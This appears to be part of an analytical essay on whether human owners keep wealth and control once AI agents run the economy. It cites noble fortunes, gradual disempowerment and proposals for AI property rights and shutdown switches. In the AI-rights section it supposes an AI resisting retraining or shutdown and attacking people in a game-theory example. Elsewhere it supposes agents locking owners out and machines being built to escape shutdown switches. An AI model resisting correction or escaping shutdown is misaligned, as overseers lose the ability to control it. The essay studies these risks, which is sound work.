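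Human owners as a group can lose wealth only if a non-human gains it. AI can't own property under present law, so whatever Ruth loses goes to other people, such as shareholders in the company that rents her the agents, or to the state, and people would still hold all the titles. But AI could gain control of wealth without owning it. Agents could accumulate profits inside firms that people own only on paper, as Ruth's expansion agent did for ten years. They could also run companies with no human owner, if a court accepted one of Shawn Bayern's methods for creating such companies. Apart from these two cases, Millidge's dilution moves wealth from people to AI only if the law lets AI own things.

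### What happened to noble fortunes

Historical data support part of Millidge's account. *The Wealth of the Richest* (Bengtsson, Missiaia and colleagues, 2017) uses Swedish court inventories of dead people's property. It samples more than 200 nobles in each of four years between 1750 and 1900 and compares them with about 4,000 commoners.

| Swedish nobles | 1750 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all private wealth | 29% | 5% |
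| Average noble's wealth compared with the average Swede's | 60 times | 19 times |
| Nobles poorer than the average Swede | About 10% | 40% |
| Share of noble wealth held by the richest tenth of nobles | 70% | 82% |

The Swedish nobles' share of wealth fell by an average of about 1.2% a year, which halves it every 59 years. The decline was similar in Paris, from 30% of private wealth in 1847 to 15% in 1911. But part of the Swedish fall occurred because nobles became a smaller part of the population, which the figures imply went from about 0.5% to about 0.26%. The average noble's wealth relative to other Swedes' therefore fell by two-thirds, less than the five-sixths fall in the group's share.

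An old form of capital can do well in a new economy if nobody can make more of it, as land did in Sweden. Counts and barons had 37% of their wealth in rural property in 1750 and 69% in 1900, and over that period they went from being three times as rich as untitled nobles to five times as rich. The untitled nobles moved from land into loans and shares, which made up 53% of their wealth by 1900. Bengtsson and colleagues think rising land prices probably explain much of the widening gap, since they rose about ten times as much as consumer prices between 1850 and 1900. Ruth's plot might gain value in the same way, but a model she owns could become worthless when a better one appears.

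British aristocrats stayed rich for longer. In *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, Bond and Morton (2024) examined the wealth that hereditary peers left when they died. They found that the decline began only after the First World War, long after Britain had industrialised, and was not linked to the price of farmland. Peers' average wealth fell from over £20 million in today's money in the early twentieth century to about £5 million later, according to The Conversation's *The British aristocracy*.

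The timing suggests that war and taxes did more damage to the peers than industrialists did. Other rich people's share of wealth shrank at the same time. Britain doubled its top rate of inheritance tax to 40% in 1920 and had raised it to 80% by 1950. Some of the recorded fall probably reflects tax avoidance, because the records exclude wealth that peers had moved into trusts.

One objection to Millidge is that the heirs of noble families are still rich on average. That is true of British peers, but they were always a tiny group, and the Crown kept adding newly rich people to it. Sweden is a fairer test because its House of Nobility has listed every noble family since 1626, including those that later lost their money. Many Swedish heirs did badly, and a few magnates did extremely well. Nobles no longer govern either country, so even the heirs who kept their fortunes lost the political power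 that once came with them.

Another objection is that aristocrats had no loyal AI. Their managers and tenants worked for themselves, while loyal AI agents would find new industries for Ruth, estimate what each tenant could pay, and tell her truthfully what they had done. Such agents would close most of the information gap and reduce how much value goes to newcomers. But if every owner had equally good agents, Ruth would only keep pace with the others. The agents would also have to be loyal to her in particular, which owning shares in an AI company does not ensure, since a million people can hold shares without having any say in the values its engineers train into the model.

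### Who enforces the title

Ruth's title has value only as far as courts and police enforce it. If squatters occupy the warehouse, or its agents lock her out, she needs somebody to remove them. She could hold the right for the rest of her life, and so meet the first of the five conditions, but she would fail the fifth if the courts stopped enforcing her right.

States have looked after their people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave governments reasons to build schools and extend political rights. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this need may have done more than elections to keep governments responsive. Even a dictator needs police, who are drawn from the population and may refuse an order. If AI does the work, generates the taxable profits and does the policing, a government loses these reasons to care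 what people want. This can happen without anyone planning it, as each government automates to save money or keep up with its rivals.

Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue and depends less on its citizens. *Position* (2026) uses the same comparison to urge governments to tax the use of AI before they lose the incentive to do so. It exaggerates when it describes most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. Many receive generous benefits but have little say in government. Their situation is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues also describe absolute disempowerment, in which AI outbids people for land and energy until they struggle to meet basic needs.

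An automated firm would go on earning profits and paying taxes if somebody else held the shares, so the state's need for taxes doesn't make its owner safer than a worker. When governments seized farms and factories in the past, they often lost the effort and knowledge of the people who ran them. If a government took Ruth's warehouse, the same agents could be setting the same prices the next morning. Living on state payments instead of property wouldn't make her safer either. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government which distributes the income from AI gains economic power over its citizens as they lose theirs over it.

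Trammell and Ho (2026) reply in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that this view may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labour has little market value, especially the old. Dwarkesh Patel estimates that Americans with six-figure incomes pay roughly 20% of their income to old people, and he thinks they do so mainly because it is easier than breaking the law or emigrating. He thinks AI might support people on similar terms if the law treated AI reasonably well.

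These transfers show that people can keep a claim on income without working for it. But pensioners have relatives who work, and the workers who fund their pensions expect to grow old themselves. A reader commenting on Patel's essay adds that groups have rarely, if ever, kept political power after losing all their economic power, and gives the European aristocracy as an example. If people's income depends on their votes, they need those votes to keep counting after their work loses its value.

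The state can also override owners without taking their legal title. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic's owners kept their shares throughout, but for 19 days their residual control rights did not let them put the models back on sale, because the government had already decided the question.

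Overrides could become much easier to carry out. Alexander suggests that the White House might ask AI companies to have their models obey the government rather than the company when the two conflict. If Ruth's agents ran on such a model, an official could stop her warehouse without a court order or a bailiff. Alexander sees this as a way for a democratic government to keep control of AI, but it would work equally well for a government that had stopped being democratic.

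### Whether AI should own property too

Some people think human owners would be safer if AI had property of its own to lose. Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* starts from present law, under which an AI belongs to the company that made it. Suppose the AI's goals overlap with the company's by 40%, and a replacement's would overlap by 80%. The company wants to switch off or retrain the AI. Either would stop the AI from pursuing its goals, so it has a reason to resist, and both sides know this.

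In an invented example, people and AI each get 3 if both stay peaceful and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. Salib and Goldstein would let AI make contracts, own property and sue for damage, so that people and AI could trade. If continuing trade is worth another 2 to each side, peace gives each of them 5, while a surprise attack still gives the attacker only 4. A side that expects an attack would still do better to attack too, so trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it.

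If AI could own property, courts could also punish an AI with savings by fining it, whereas Delaware's draft law provides no way to punish AI. Salib and Goldstein see the power to fine AI as the basis for giving it legal duties as well as rights.

Their argument requires people to have something that AI would buy. They expect comparative advantage to preserve some of the value of human labour even if AI becomes better at everything. An AI that earns £10,000 an hour from research would lose money by spending an hour on bookkeeping that a person would do for £200. But if somebody can run another copy of the AI for £5 an hour, the copy can do the bookkeeping, and the person has to compete with that price.

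In the online discussion *AI rights for human safety*, a reader asks whether capable AIs with property rights would soon own everything. A co-author replies that people may keep an advantage in producing some goods, and cites cost disease, the tendency for more spending to go to work that machines haven't made cheaper. That might slow the transfer of wealth but wouldn't necessarily stop it. Letting AIs own property would also remove the legal barrier that keeps Millidge's leak in human hands.

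Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs with property would respect human property, even if they didn't want human labour, because taking it would make every other owner fear being next. All the non-federal property in Alaska is worth about $1 trillion, and the other 49 states could change the constitution and take it. He thinks the main reason they don't is that nobody would feel their own property was safe afterwards. An AI with investments would have a similar reason to leave Ruth's warehouse alone, even if she produced nothing.

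Assadi also cites Russia, where the Bolsheviks seized most land and factories after the 1917 revolution. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he says that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. The country was also fighting a civil war, and many people had stopped working for a state that took what they produced. AI agents without property might keep working no matter who owned the factory, so seizing it would do less damage. Assadi's proposal partly addresses this, because agents with wages and savings could also stop working or investing.

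The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, objected that AIs could adopt a rule of taking property only from those who produce nothing, which would leave an AI that still did useful work with little to fear. Assadi replied that each AI may expect a better one to make it obsolete, so it would not want such a rule, just as a worker who hopes to retire would not. Filan thought AIs might avoid obsolescence because they are easier to upgrade than people, and Assadi asked why people couldn't be upgraded too. If Filan is right, the safety of Ruth's property depends on whether the most capable AIs ever expect to live on their savings.

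Assadi accepts that his argument fails if one AI becomes so powerful so quickly that it need not take other owners into account. In January 2026 he put the chance of AI software improving itself explosively at 5% to 10%, mainly because he expected chips and data to run short. Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude leads has risen since then, which suggests that people may slow AI research less than they once did, though chips and data could still run short.

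Assadi notes that Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach but doesn't take his stall, because both are subject to the same law. He contrasts this with nineteenth-century Tasmania, where British settlers destroyed a society that had much simpler technology and no authorities the settlers could negotiate with. He expects AI to behave more like Amazon if it joins the human economy gradually, and he thinks giving it property early would help.

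His argument is weaker against partial losses. Britain's top inheritance tax rate of 80% didn't stop other owners from saving and investing, perhaps because the tax had known limits and came through Parliament. AIs with influence over the law could tax human property heavily in the same orderly way without frightening anyone who didn't have to pay.

This kind of protection would also reduce Ruth's control. Under Assadi's proposal, people could own land and companies but not AIs, which could refuse work and demand wages. Ruth would again have an employee like Tom, and an agent she had paid to train could demand better terms by threatening to leave. Assadi expects companies to prevent this by training AIs that want to repay their costs. But an agent that is generous to its developer won't necessarily be generous to Ruth, who is only its employer.

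### Cash, shares and switches

People could also try to hold something harder to take away. Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals for sharing AI's gains by how much control each would give citizens over the capital that produces the income.

| Arrangement | What citizens have | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners of the robots | The owners stop giving or change the terms |
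| Universal basic income | Regular cash and a vote for the government that pays it | The government stops supporting people whose labour it doesn't need |
| Sovereign wealth fund | A vote for a government that owns shares in firms | The government doesn't use the shares as citizens want |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares, usually with dividends and perhaps votes | People sell the shares, or the shares carry no votes |
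| Universal basic capital with switches | Shares, and a device that can direct, stop or destroy a particular machine | Somebody misuses a switch on critical infrastructure |

If Ruth received only cash, she would depend on the government deciding to keep paying her. Shares would entitle her to dividends even if the firm moved abroad, though a court there would still have to recognise them. She would also be in the weak position of any small shareholder. Trammell and Ho point out that control has more than one dimension, and a government fund that used a large stake aggressively might influence firms more than millions of people with a few shares each.

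People could use a cash income to buy shares, but Trammell and Ho give three reasons why the government might hand out capital instead. Many people might save too little because they grew up in a world where they could always work. Widespread ownership would also keep a few very rich owners from using their machines to gain political power. And a large fund might be able to invest in private firms that are closed to small savers, which would ease the problem Millidge raises, that it is hard to invest in everything.

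A switch comes closest to the control workers have now. Trammell and Ho compare it to a strike, in which workers stop production by withdrawing their labour. Ruth could stop a machine without persuading a court or an agent, so she would easily meet the third condition for that machine. She might also need the fifth less, since anyone who took her property would risk losing the use of it.

They also warn that a badly designed system would carry immense risks. Suppose a region's electricity depends on 200 machines, and the holder of each machine's switch has a 1% chance per year of using it by mistake or out of spite. The chance that at least one machine stops in a given year is about 87%. Engineers could add enough spare capacity to make a single stoppage harmless, but then one owner's threat to stop a machine would be harmless too, and citizens would have to act together, as strikers do.

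The switches would have to stay out of the agents' reach, and new machines would need them too. Otherwise an automated economy could escape the threat of shutdown by building machines without switches, because the machines that people could stop would make up a smaller share of production each year. A government would therefore have to require switches for as long as firms built machines, even after it no longer needed its citizens' work.
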